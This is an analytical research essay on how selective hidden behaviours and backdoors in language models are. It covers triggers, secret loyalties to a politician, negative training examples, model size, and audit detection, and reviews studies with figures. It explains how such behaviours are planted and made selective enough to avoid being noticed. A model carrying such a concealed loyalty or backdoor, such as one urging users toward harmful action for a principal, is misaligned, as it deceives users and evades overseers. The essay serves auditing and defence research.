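# Model size, negative training examples and the selectivity of hidden behaviours in language models

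## What a hidden behaviour is and what makes it selective

A hidden behaviour is something a language model has learned to do only under a particular condition and does not disclose the rest of the time. In most conversations, the model answers like any other assistant. When the activation condition holds, it does something its users have no reason to expect. Security researchers call a deliberately planted hidden behaviour a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a conditional instruction the model has learned, which tells it to do a particular thing if a particular phrase appears.

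Such a behaviour can enter a model through fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of conversations. This training adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that make up the network) so that the replies in those conversations become more probable. The set can include positive examples, in which the condition holds and the reply shows the behaviour. Researchers deliberately give models problematic traits in this way in order to study them, and call the resulting models model organisms, after the fruit flies and mice used in biology. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 of them with 14 different behaviours, none of which the models disclose when asked directly.

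Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) give a harmless example in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion parameters, to answer with a Voldemort quotation when the user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. The condition has two parts, the franchise and the obsessive tone, and neither is enough alone.

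Other conditions are much cruder, such as a fixed word or phrase, which is called a trigger. In *Gaperon* (2025), a family of English-French language models, a sequence of three Latin words switches the output from English to French, and another sequence switches it to German. The developers put 25,600 samples for each trigger into the pretraining text, and the switch worked in 98% to 99% of cases. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies this ready-made language switch, partly because training a harmful trigger raises ethical problems and harmful triggers can degrade a model's behaviour well outside the cases they were made for.

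### Two scales of breadth

Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, discuss models that covertly advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, such as a state or a company executive. They place such loyalties on two scales, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises. Activation breadth is the range of situations that bring out the behaviour, from a narrow trigger defined by an attacker to any context in which the model itself decides to act. Action breadth ranges from a single prespecified action to whatever the model judges would serve the principal.

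The scales also apply to behaviours unrelated to loyalty. The Latin phrase is a narrow trigger, and its only effect is a single change of language. The Voldemort model is a little wider in activation, since people can gush about Harry Potter in many ways, and about as narrow in action. One of the third-party models that Haselhorst and colleagues examined gives near-random answers to multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contains a password, so many situations activate the behaviour, but the action is always the same. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models whose loyalty to one politician appears in narrow circumstances but takes varied forms.

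Selectivity, meaning how closely a behaviour keeps to its condition, is harder to determine when the condition is broader. A simple program can check whether the Latin phrase was present. For the Voldemort model, someone has to decide how much enthusiasm counts as obsession. For a model that assesses every conversation for an opportunity to act, nobody has a list of the conversations in which it should have done nothing, so a mistaken activation may be hard to distinguish from a well-judged one.

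### Activation rate and selectivity

Suppose testers run the Voldemort model on one set of conversations in which the user is obsessed with Harry Potter and on another set in which the user is not. Two numbers then describe the result:

*r* = P(behaviour | condition holds)

*s* = 1 − P(behaviour | condition absent)

The activation rate *r* is the share of the first set in which the quotation appears. The probability subtracted in the second line is the false-activation rate, which papers also call the false-triggered rate, the misfire rate or leakage. Selectivity *s* is the share of the second set in which the model behaves normally. A string search can find a known quotation. For behaviours without fixed wording, researchers usually give the transcript to a second language model, called a judge, with a description of what to look for.

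Neither activation rate nor selectivity means much alone, because a model can get perfect selectivity by never quoting Voldemort, or a perfect activation rate by quoting him in every reply. A model may also learn one before the other. Haselhorst and colleagues found that early in training, their model showed the behaviour on a significant fraction of the prompts that should not have triggered it. The finished model had an activation rate of 1.0 and a false-activation rate of 0.00.

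Work on triggers often uses a different pair of measures. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small models to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, and then poisoned the training data so that the opening words "Quartz ledger:" made the models agree with the user. The attack success rate, the share of triggered questions on which the model agrees with the user's wrong answer, is an activation rate. Clean accuracy, the share of untriggered questions that the model answers correctly, is similar to selectivity but also falls when the model simply doesn't know the capital. It was about 0.88 for Khilar's models, and the missing 12% would include both these errors and any misfires.

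### Near-misses need their own numbers

A single value of *s* is a problem because "condition absent" covers nearly every conversation people have with chatbots. A request for a bread recipe, a school essay about Hogwarts and excited fan mail about Star Wars all lack the Voldemort model's condition. The essay and the fan mail are near-misses because they resemble conversations that meet the condition but lack one required feature.

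The table describes three hypothetical versions of the model, each of which has learned a different rule and follows it perfectly. The first column of figures gives the activation rate, and the others give selectivity.

| Rule the model has learned | Obsessed with Harry Potter (*r*) | Harry Potter, no obsession (*s*) | Obsessed with another franchise (*s*) | Bread recipe (*s*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
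| Quote Voldemort whenever Harry Potter comes up | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Quote Voldemort whenever the user is obsessed with any franchise | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Quote Voldemort only when both features are present | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A tester cannot distinguish these models with prompts about bread recipes, however many they try. An average score over the near-misses is not much more informative, because it depends as much on the mix of prompts in the test set as on the model. For example, the model that reacts to any mention of Harry Potter scores 50% on a test set with equal numbers of the two near-misses, but 90% if only a tenth of the set is about Harry Potter.

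A loyalty has two corresponding kinds of near-miss. In the wrong situation, the principal is right but the circumstances that should set off the loyalty are missing. With the wrong principal, the circumstances are right but somebody else stands to gain. Lamerton and Roger report a separate selectivity for each. Fixed triggers have near-misses too. Khilar trained decoys alongside the real trigger, using phrases that share part of its wording but are paired with honest answers.

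False activation can be very rare on ordinary prompts. In *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026), 59 of 75 model organisms never misfired in 1,000 prompts without the trigger, and none misfired more than five times. The misfires clustered on a handful of prompts, mostly requests to transform a given input, such as cleaning up code or decoding a cipher. The same prompts recurred across training runs and base models.

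Figures like these do not show that a behaviour is well contained. Two of Lamerton and Roger's seven-billion-parameter models had drifted almost equally little from the original model on ordinary chat, yet the one trained without negative examples misfired on 22% of wrong-situation near-misses and the other on 1.5%. Their training recipe included KL regularisation, a penalty for moving the model's output probabilities away from those of the original on chosen inputs, in this case ordinary conversations. Such a penalty keeps the model close to the original on bread recipes, but there is no particular reason to expect the same on essays about Hogwarts.

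### What a few per cent amounts to

The difference between a 20% and a 2% false-activation rate looks larger when base rates are taken into account. Suppose a model handles 1,000,000 conversations, of which 10 meet the activation condition and 1,000 are near-misses. Suppose also that the behaviour appears in 80% of the conversations that meet the condition and in none of the 998,990 that are neither. It then appears 8 times where it should. It also appears 200 times where it should not if the false-activation rate on near-misses is 20%, and 20 times if the rate is 2%.

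So fewer than 4% of the behaviour's appearances are genuine in the less selective model (8 of 208), compared with about 29% in the more selective one (8 of 28). Most appearances are false even at a selectivity of 98%, because near-misses outnumber real triggers a hundred to one.

This result depends heavily on the assumption about ordinary chat. If a model has no false activations on 1,000 test prompts, its true rate of false activation could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence. At that rate, 998,990 ordinary conversations would produce about 3,000 misfires, far more than the near-misses produce. Ordinary chat therefore needs its own value of *s* and a much larger test than near-misses do.

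Someone who wants the behaviour to stay unnoticed has reason to avoid false activations, because each one may lead a user to report something odd. The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* describes an attacker who tries to train a narrow loyalty to one dictator but gets a model that supports authoritarian regimes in general, which exposes the hidden loyalty. According to the essay, though, there is little evidence so far that such spread hinders attackers.

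False activations are often the easiest way to find a hidden behaviour. An auditor who reads conversations at random would go through about 4,800, on average, before finding the behaviour in the less selective model, and about 36,000 in the more selective one. An auditor who already suspects a link to Harry Potter can write near-misses instead, and would need about five for the less selective model and about fifty for the more selective one. False activations also help with fixed triggers. Microsoft found that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger can still activate a backdoor at high rates, so the auditor need not guess the exact phrase. However, false activations suggest a wider condition than the real one. Someone who sees the Voldemort model misfire on a school essay will reasonably guess that it reacts to Harry Potter in general.

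An auditor who can inspect a model's internal signals can still detect signs of a hidden behaviour that is highly selective in the model's outputs. Haselhorst and colleagues trained a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's internal signals on ordinary prompts, then looked for prompts on which the two still differed. They scored 518 groups of ten prompts each. By one of their two measures, the models differed most on the group of plain Harry Potter prompts, with no obsession in them, even though the finished model's false-activation rate was 0.00. The researchers had added a few groups close to the trigger by hand, so an auditor without such prompts might find the behaviour harder to detect.

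### Three things called negative examples

An obvious remedy for false activations is to show the model examples of where the behaviour does not belong. Here, a negative example is a training conversation in which the condition does not hold and the reply is ordinary, such as a question about Hogwarts with a plain answer. The bread recipe is also a negative example, but an easy one. Haselhorst and colleagues drew 90% of their training data from general instructions and split the remaining 10% about evenly between positive examples and near-miss negatives. Positive-only training means fine-tuning on positive examples without negative ones, and positive-plus-negative training uses both.

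Researchers use the same words for two other practices, so it is easy to misapply results from one to another. The contrast examples just described contain only replies that the trainer wants, whereas the other two practices show the model unwanted text.

One of them is penalising outputs. The training data contain a reply that the model should not give, often next to a preferred one, and training lowers the unwanted reply's probability relative to the preferred one. In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), preference training meant to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests instead cut its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. The preferred replies can also lose probability, especially when the model represents the two replies in a pair similarly, and here some of that probability went to harmful answers. Filtering out the pairs most responsible largely fixed the problem.

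Penalising a model for producing some text can also teach it that text. *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text* (2023) reports a test with random passwords. Training penalised a small model for producing certain passwords after the word "regular", then rewarded it for producing most of those passwords after the word "reverse". The few passwords held back from the second step, which the model had only been penalised for producing, also became more likely after "reverse", by 13% on average relative to chance. The effect was small and depended on the model and on freezing half of the network.

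The other practice is training on text that warns against a behaviour. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter model on insecure code under labels such as "DO NOT USE". The model then produced insecure code 76.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% after training on the same kind of code without warnings and 16.7% with no fine-tuning. It copied the warnings along with the code. Training on extra secure code, which is closer to a contrast example, lowered the rate to 10.0%.

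Training a model on warnings about a behaviour does not always teach it that behaviour, and the effect may depend on whether the text demonstrates the behaviour. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task while defeating its purpose. Documents describing an assistant that never reward hacks lowered the rate of reward hacking in their largest model from 4.7% to 3.5%, though reasoning about reward became somewhat more common.

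None of these findings settles whether contrast examples make a hidden behaviour more selective. Experiments need to test whether, on a model of a given size, training on positive and negative examples gives fewer false activations than training on positive examples alone. They also need to test whether a larger model, one with more parameters, keeps the behaviour closer to its condition than a smaller model trained on the same examples. Either result could differ between kinds of near-miss. Both tests also need to measure the activation rate, because anything that weakens the behaviour everywhere will raise *s*, even if the model is no better at distinguishing the condition from near-misses.

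## What theory predicts about negative examples and model size

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on pairs of a prompt and a reply. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, write its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, as the average over all pairs of

−log *p*(reply | prompt)

The loss falls as the model gives the training replies a higher probability, given their prompts. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) describes the usual method as setting the loss on the prompt's tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) to zero, so that only the replies count towards the loss.

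Suppose that every reply either clearly shows the hidden behaviour or clearly doesn't, and let *q*(*x*) be the probability that the model shows it on prompt *x*. The loss on a training pair then splits into two parts. One part depends on how the model words a reply of the right kind, and the other on whether it gives a reply of that kind at all. The second part is

positive example: −log *q*(*x*)

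negative example: −log(1 − *q*(*x*))

Positive-only training uses just the first expression, and only on prompts where the condition holds. A model that shows the behaviour on every prompt has *q* = 1 on all of these, as does a perfectly selective model, so this part of the loss is zero for both, the lowest possible value. Adding a near-miss prompt with an ordinary reply gives them different losses. The example adds 1.7 to the loss if a model would show the behaviour there with probability 0.82, but only 0.02 if the probability is 0.02.

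### Selectivity without negative examples

If a model is selective after training on positive examples alone, something other than the loss on those examples must be responsible. The most obvious candidate is the original model. Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a model trained only to continue text, on nothing but poems. On general requests, the poem-trained model beat an instruction-tuned version about 23% of the time, compared with 2.4% for the original. They noticed that models trained on one narrow task kept to its style only when a request resembled the training prompts, and otherwise wrote ordinary recipes and biographies.

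Language models seem to learn much of the match between requests and replies before fine-tuning. The original Llama-2-7B already gave an instruction's own reply a higher probability than another instruction's reply in 80.4% of comparisons, slightly more often than after instruction tuning (77.4%). Because a poem is a poor answer to a recipe request, training on poems has to overcome a very low starting probability of that reply. This protection is probably much weaker for near-misses, since a reply that urges a user to act for one politician fits a conversation about a similar politician almost as well.

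Regularisation can also help, but mainly on the prompts to which the developer applies it. Lamerton and Roger trained only small add-on matrices, a common method called LoRA, which restricts how the network can change. But limiting the size of the update may not help, because a change that makes a behaviour more likely everywhere may well be smaller than one that makes it more likely only under a three-part condition.

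As training continues and *q* approaches 1 on the positive examples, each step becomes smaller, so the spread to other prompts slows but does not reverse.

How far the behaviour spreads depends on which prompts the model treats alike. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) splits the effect of one training step into three factors, and *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the same split to language models. If the model takes a step on the pair (*x*, *y*), its log-probabilities on another prompt *x′* change by roughly

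−*η* · *A*(*x′*) · *K*(*x′*, *x*) · *G*(*x*, *y*)

Here *η* is the step size and *G* is the direction and strength of the push from the training example. *K* measures how similar the two prompts are, and is large if the parameter changes that alter the reply to *x* also alter the reply to *x′*. *A* converts the change in the network's raw outputs into a change in log-probabilities. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* applies this formula only to the first token of the reply, on the grounds that a model's safety tendencies depend largely on that token.

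A near-miss shares most of its content with the positive examples, so *K* is probably large, and training on the positive examples also strengthens the behaviour on the near-miss. Positive examples alone do nothing to counter this spread. Using near-misses as negative examples counters it where it is strongest.

### Learning a concept from positive examples

Linguists have long studied a similar problem, because children hear plenty of grammatical sentences but are seldom told which sentences are ungrammatical. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) describes a child who has guessed too large a language, one with all the sentences of English and some others. Every English sentence the child hears fits this guess, so hearing more of them will not correct it. This is often called the subset problem.

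For a hidden behaviour, the "language" is the set of prompts that should trigger the behaviour. Prompts from people obsessed with Harry Potter are a subset of all prompts about Harry Potter. If the behaviour is meant only for the smaller set but a model learns the larger one, no positive example will contradict what it has learned.

Johnson separates this from a theorem E. Mark Gold proved in 1967. In Gold's setting, a learner receives the sentences of an unknown language one at a time, in any order, and eventually sees all of them. After each sentence, it guesses the language. It succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is right and never changes. Suppose the candidates include an endless chain of languages, *L*₁, *L*₂, *L*₃ and so on, each containing the one before, and also a language *L*∞ that contains everything in the chain.

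No learner can succeed on all of these. A teacher can present sentences from *L*₁ until the learner guesses *L*₁, then sentences from *L*₂ until it guesses *L*₂, and so on. If the learner follows every time, it keeps changing its guess forever and never settles on the correct answer, *L*∞, which contains all the sentences presented. If it stops following at some stage, perhaps because it has guessed *L*∞, the teacher keeps presenting sentences from the current language and the learner remains wrong.

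In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out which collections of languages a learner can identify from positive examples. Each language must have a finite set of sentences that no smaller language in the collection contains in full. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, applied this to checking whether a model ever produces a false statement. They proved that the task is exactly as hard as identifying the set of true statements, so a detector that sees only true statements will fail for most collections. A detector that also sees false statements, labelled as false, can succeed for every countable collection.

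These results support using negative examples, but they don't show that positive-only training must leak. They concern a worst case with unlimited data, and Karbasi and colleagues' setting has no prompts. If there are only a few candidate rules, as with the three Voldemort models, a learner can succeed from positive examples alone by always choosing the smallest set that fits them. In practice, the success of positive-only training depends on whether fine-tuning similarly prefers narrow rules.

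### The size principle and why fine-tuning lacks it

Bayesian models of concept learning do have this preference. Suppose someone picks *n* examples at random from the set *h* that a concept covers. If the set has |*h*| members, the probability of getting those particular examples is

*P*(examples | *h*) = (1/|*h*|)ⁿ

if they all belong to *h*, and zero otherwise. Imagine 1,000 possible prompts about Harry Potter, of which 100 are obsessive. Three obsessive prompts are then 1,000 times as probable under the narrow concept as under the broad one, and ten are ten billion times as probable. If school essays about Hogwarts belonged to the concept, it would be strange that none had turned up. This is the size principle, and it would make more positive examples a good substitute for negative ones.

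But the principle depends on how the examples were chosen. If someone collected the prompts from a forum for obsessive fans and only then checked whether they fitted the concept, the absence of essays is evidence about the forum rather than the concept. Both concepts then fit the examples equally well, so the narrow one has no advantage.

Fine-tuning is in this second situation. The size principle requires a term for the probability of the prompts given the concept, but the fine-tuning loss includes only the probability of the reply given the prompt. A model that always quotes Voldemort and one that does so selectively therefore fit the positive examples equally well, whether there are ten or ten thousand.

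*Differential Use of Implicit Negative Evidence in Generative and Discriminative Language Learning* (Hsu and Griffiths, 2009) compared generative and discriminative learners on an invented language with four verbs and three sentence structures. One verb appeared 18 times in the first structure, always grammatically, and six times in the third, always ungrammatically, but never in the second. The generative learner, which models how the sentences were produced, treated this absence as evidence and rejected the verb in the second structure. The discriminative learner, logistic regression, only learns to label the sentences it receives. It accepted the verb in the second structure because the verb and the structure had each mostly occurred in grammatical sentences.

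The researchers taught 22 participants the same sentences in one of two ways. Those who listened to an adult who always spoke correctly tended to reject the missing combination, while those who judged sentences and received corrections tended to accept it.

The logistic model's mistake is worrying for hidden behaviours because 24 of the model's 96 sentences were negative examples, yet none covered the combination in question. A developer can leave the same gap by including thousands of ordinary conversations but no near-misses.

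Scoring prompts as well as replies probably wouldn't be enough to restore the size principle. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) proposes a loss of this kind, for other reasons. A language model reads the prompt before it writes the reply, so the new loss is the sum of −log *p*(prompt) and −log *p*(reply | prompt). Two models can predict prompts equally well even if one always shows the behaviour and the other is selective, and they would still have the same loss on positive examples.

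### A toy model with three features

A small calculation makes the argument more concrete. Consider a loyalty with a three-part condition: the user supports the principal, holds extreme views and wants to act on them. Let the probability of the behaviour be

*q* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃

Each *x* is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. The logit is *z*, the bias is *b* and the weights are the *w*s. The bias starts at −6 and the weights start at 0, which gives every prompt a probability of about 0.2%.

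Every positive example has all three features, so each training step raises the bias and the three weights by the same amount. To bring the logit of the positive examples from −6 to 4, each of the four has to rise by 2.5. The bias ends at −3.5 and each weight at 2.5.

A near-miss with two features then has a logit of −3.5 + 2.5 + 2.5 = 1.5, or a probability of 82%. Its logit rises by three quarters as much as the logit of a positive example, because the two share three of the four parameters that changed (the bias and two weights). This fraction corresponds to *K* in the toy model.

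The table compares this with two other kinds of training that reach the same activation rate.

| Training | Bias | Each weight | Three features | Two | One | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive examples only | −3.5 | 2.5 | 98% | 82% | 27% | 3% |
| Positive examples, with prompts that have no features held at their starting logit | −6 | 3.3 | 98% | 66% | 6% | 0.2% |
| Positive examples and all kinds of two-feature negative, with a target logit of −4 | −20 | 8 | 98% | 2% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |

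The middle row imitates a KL penalty on ordinary chat. It removes almost all false activations on prompts with no features, but two thirds of the closest near-misses still set off the behaviour. The negatives in the last row reduce that share to 2%, and they also prevent false activations in the easier cases, which the training set did not contain.

A sharper boundary requires a bigger change to the model. The parameters in the last row are almost four times as far from their starting point, in straight-line distance, as those in the first row. A tight limit on the update, even one meant to keep a behaviour narrow, could therefore prevent the model from learning where the behaviour should stop.

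Incomplete negative examples can make some false activations more likely. Suppose the only negatives are users who support the principal and hold extreme views but don't want to act. Training to the same target logits then raises the weight on the wish to act to 8, while the other two weights end at about 0.7. The model handles the near-misses it has seen, but its false-activation rate for extreme users who want to act for somebody else is 97%, compared with 82% when there are no negatives.

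This toy is an illustration and not a model of a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, so its percentages are not forecasts. Its features are fixed and simply add up, whereas a transformer can form new combinations of features and change them during training. Treating the similarity between examples as fixed does have some support. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) reports that fine-tuning often behaved that way across 14 language-understanding tasks if the inputs included a meaningful prompt. However, those experiments tested only one older kind of model on classification from a few examples, and the theory covers only the early stage of training.

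### Arguments about model size

The loss has no term for the number of parameters, so the argument for an effect of size is less rigorous than the argument for negative examples. It rests on plausible claims about larger models, which lead to conflicting predictions.

The most natural claim is that a larger model better separates similar people and similar intentions. A small model may represent two politicians from the same party in nearly the same way. If it does, training on one will also change its replies about the other. The toy model can represent a finer distinction as an extra feature that is present only when all three parts of the condition hold. With this feature, positive-only training spreads the same rise in the logit over five numbers, and a near-miss with two parts of the condition shares three of them. The false-activation rate for such near-misses falls from 82% to 50%.

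But larger models may also generalise more abstractly. From replies that encourage one politician's extreme supporters, a model could learn something like "help political extremists" or "give harmful advice". Later sections describe experiments in which the effects of narrow training did spread widely. In the toy model, this kind of generalisation corresponds to an extra feature that the positive examples share with the near-misses. A near-miss then shares four of the five numbers, and the rate rises from 82% to 88%.

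A richer representation can make a behaviour either narrower or broader, depending on which feature training strengthens. The effect may also differ between kinds of near-miss. A larger model might be better at telling a joke from a real intention but still treat similar politicians as interchangeable, if it has learned to respond to a political cause rather than a particular person.

Another argument is that larger models learn from fewer examples, but it is not obvious that this would make them more selective. In the toy model, the false-activation rate depends on the final logit, not on the number of examples it took to get there. If a larger model reaches a high activation rate early and training continues, the extra steps raise the false-activation rate, which for two-feature near-misses is 99% by the time the positive examples reach a logit of 8. It is also doubtful that larger models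 need fewer examples to learn backdoors. Souly and colleagues (2025), whom Lamerton and Roger cite, found that around 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor during pretraining in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

Larger models may also refuse harmful requests more often to begin with. If the toy model starts with a bias of −10 instead of −6, training it only on positive examples to the same activation rate gives a false activation rate of 62% on two-feature near-misses, instead of 82%. The features have to contribute more to the final logit because the bias starts lower.

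Lamerton and Roger's tests weakly suggest that a small model can start rather close to the loyal behaviour. They had an automated auditor play the principal's angry supporters, who wanted to take extreme action, and the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model gave loyal-looking replies in 70% of the conversations. With only 20 conversations, the true rate could be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. Such a model may produce apparent false activations that the training didn't cause.

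However, I would not put much weight on refusal as an argument about size. Refusal depends on how developers trained the original model, and it is irrelevant to a harmless behaviour such as quoting Voldemort.

### Predictions

The clearest prediction is that models trained only on positive examples will misfire mostly on near-misses, and more often when a near-miss shares more features with those examples. The 22% rate that Lamerton and Roger measured on one kind of near-miss fits this, but a full test would vary the number of missing features. If false activations were as common on unrelated text, such as bread recipes, as on near-misses, similarity would be a poor explanation.

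Negative examples should help most with the kinds of near-miss they cover. A developer could test this by leaving out one kind at a time. Judging by the toy model, a language model may handle the omitted kind worse than it would after training on positive examples alone.

Longer training on positive examples should raise both the activation rate and the false-activation rate. Two models should therefore be compared at the same activation rate.

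Model size should matter most where negative examples are missing. Without them, selectivity depends on which prompts the original model treats alike. This could easily change with size, but the theory does not predict whether the larger or the smaller model will be more selective. When negative examples give good coverage, any model that can represent the distinction between prompts that should and should not trigger the behaviour can learn it. In the two five-number versions of the toy model, adding negatives lowers the figure for the closest near-misses from 50% and 88% to 2% in each.

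Models too small to represent the distinction are an exception. If a model cannot tell a positive example from a near-miss, it has to give both the same *q*, and with equal numbers of each, the loss is lowest at *q* = 0.5. Negative examples would then reduce the activation rate as well as the false activations. Model size could therefore affect the activation rate even when negatives are present.

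If models of different sizes all score close to 100% selectivity after training with negatives, their scores are too close together to show much about the effect of size. It would be more informative to train models of several sizes on positive examples alone and test each on the same near-misses.

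## The experiment that varied both model size and negative examples

Lamerton and Roger come closest to running the experiment needed to test the theory. They trained loyal models of three sizes with negative examples, and a medium-sized one without them. A full comparison would also include a small and a large model trained on positive examples alone, the two models in which size is most likely to matter.

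### The four loyal models

All four models started as versions of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, a family of open chat models, with 1.5, 7 or 32 billion parameters. Training made them loyal to one politician, whom Lamerton and Roger do not name. If a user holds extreme views and acting on them would help this politician, the model encourages the user to act, even if the act is harmful. In other conversations it should behave like a standard assistant.

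Two other language models, DeepSeek 3.1 and Llama 3.3, wrote the 60,237 multi-turn training conversations. About 39,000 (65%) are positive examples. The rest are near-misses with either the wrong situation or the wrong principal, such as an extreme user who supports another Western head of state. Lamerton and Roger describe the replies to both kinds of near-miss as refusals, but one published reply from the finished model is closer to ordinary advice, suggesting that a discouraged but peaceful supporter could join an advocacy group.

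The fourth model has seven billion parameters and was trained on positive examples only. Like the others, it was trained with a KL penalty on ordinary chat. The chat came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and supplied 15% of the training signal.

Grok-4 wrote new test conversations with kinds of user, writing styles and patterns of escalation that were not in the training data. Each model was tested on 200 conversations that met the activation condition, 200 with the right politician in the wrong situation, and 100 with the wrong politician. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged every reply, and a conversation counted as an activation if it contained even one loyal reply. Since a conversation has about ten replies, a false-activation rate of 2% could mean that only one reply in 500 was loyal.

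### Results at the three sizes

The brackets in the table give 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Activation rate | Selectivity, wrong situation | Selectivity, wrong principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, with negatives | 70.0% [63.3 to 75.9] | 98.0% [95.0 to 99.2] | 99% [94.6 to 99.8] |
| 7B, with negatives | 69.5% [62.8 to 75.5] | 98.5% [95.7 to 99.5] | 100% [96.3 to 100] |
| 32B, with negatives | 70.0% [63.3 to 75.9] | 97.5% [94.3 to 98.9] | 100% [96.3 to 100] |
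| 7B, positives only | 77.0% [70.7 to 82.3] | 78.0% [71.8 to 83.2] | 81.0% [72.2 to 87.5] |

In the wrong situation, the three models trained with negatives misfired 4, 3 and 5 times in 200 conversations, while the positive-only model misfired 44 times. The misfire rates of the two seven-billion-parameter models differ by 20.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 15 to 27 points. With the wrong principal, the one trained with negatives misfired 0 times in 100 and the positive-only one 19 times. These gaps are far too large to be explained by the choice of test conversations.

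Some of the gap could come from a weaker loyalty rather than better discrimination between situations, since the model trained with negatives also activated less often when it should have. But this can explain only a small part of it. If the negatives had lowered the logit of activation by the same amount in every conversation, that amount would have to be about 0.38 to bring the rate of correct activation down from 77.0% to 69.5%. The same drop would reduce activations in the wrong situation only from 22% to 16%, whereas the actual rate was 1.5%.

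The activation rates are almost identical across a twentyfold range of model size, which makes the comparison between sizes fair in one important respect. The rates are so close that some of the test conversations may fail to set off the loyalty in any model, but Lamerton and Roger don't report whether the same conversations failed each time. The largest model misfired in the wrong situation half a percentage point more often than the smallest, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about three points less often to four points more often.

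There is no sign that size helps. A large benefit is ruled out because the smallest model is already at 98%, but a smaller benefit is still possible. With 200 conversations per model, the test could easily miss one model misfiring twice as often as another.

### Where the positive-only model misfires

Lamerton and Roger break down the positive-only model's errors across the two equal halves of the wrong-situation test set. In one half, the user holds no extreme view, and the model misfired in 5 of 100 conversations (interval 2% to 11%). In the other, the user is extreme but opposes the politician, and the model misfired in 39 of 100 (interval 30% to 49%). The rates are very different, even allowing for the small samples.

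The model's selectivity is therefore 95% on the half of the conversations that came from users without extreme views and 61% on the half that came from extreme opponents. The reported 78% is the average of the two. It would have been about 92% if nine tenths of the conversations had come from users without extreme views, and about 64% if nine tenths had come from extreme opponents.

All three kinds of near-miss have something in common with the positive examples, but the model treats them very differently:

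| User in the test conversation | Misfires in 100 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No extreme view | 5 | 2.2 to 11.2 |
| Extreme, supports another politician | 19 | 12.5 to 27.8 |
| Extreme, opposes the politician | 39 | 30.0 to 48.8 |

The toy model in the previous section gave the same false-activation rate whichever feature was missing. Here, removing the extreme views affected the rate much more than changing the politician. One likely reason is that encouraging violence is a strange reply to a peaceful question, so the original model would have given it a very low probability. A reply about drastic action is less strange when the request comes from an angry extremist, whichever politician would benefit.

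The order of the other two rates suggests that the politician's name matters more than whether the user supports the politician. Users who oppose the politician set off the behaviour about twice as often as users who want to help someone else. Lamerton and Roger conclude that the model learned to react to "extreme content concerning A", where A is the politician, instead of extreme content that would help A. A model trained only on examples with supporters can learn the behaviour without distinguishing supporters from opponents.

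However, it is unclear what the model did in those 39 conversations. It may have encouraged an opponent to harm the politician, which would show a general willingness to assist extremists, or tried to steer the opponent towards helping the politician. Only the latter would be loyalty to the politician in the wrong context. The judge's instructions define the behaviour as encouraging extreme actions that benefit the politician. They also list, as an edge case, replies that encourage extreme action for somebody else, such as an opponent, but don't specify how to score them. The same gap affects the test with other politicians, where Lamerton and Roger's check of the judge suggests a true rate closer to 13% than 19%.

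That test included eight alternative politicians, and the misfires were spread unevenly among them. One politician accounted for 9 of the 19 misfires, in only 17 conversations, while another had none in 11. According to Lamerton and Roger, politicians from the same political cluster as the principal set off the loyalty most readily. This is what one would expect if the original model represents similar politicians in similar ways.

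But most of the evidence for this pattern comes from a single politician. The other seven had 10 misfires in 83 conversations, or about 12%. Their individual rates range from 0% to 25%, but some are based on as few as four conversations, so chance could produce that spread. Lamerton and Roger also keep the alternatives anonymous and give no measure of how similar each one is to the principal, so readers cannot check the ranking. A safer conclusion is that the model confused its principal with one politician, and perhaps to a lesser degree with several others.

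On ordinary chat, Lamerton and Roger measured only the drift in the positive-only model's output probabilities. They did not count loyal replies, so these tests do not show how often the model misfires there. The results fit the prediction that near-misses closer to the positive examples cause more false activations, but they do not show whether it holds for bread recipes.

### The earlier figures and the disappearing size effect

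Lamerton and Roger described the project in a forum post before the paper came out, giving figures quite different from the paper's. The table compares the two sets.

| Measure | Version | 1.5B | 7B | 32B | 7B, positives only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation rate | Post | 85% | 93% | 87% | 91% |
| | Paper | 70.0% | 69.5% | 70.0% | 77.0% |
| Selectivity, wrong situation | Post | 75% | 73% | 85% | 26% |
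| | Paper | 98.0% | 98.5% | 97.5% | 78.0% |
| Selectivity, wrong principal | Post | 93% | 94% | 100% | 82% |
| | Paper | 99% | 100% | 100% | 81.0% |

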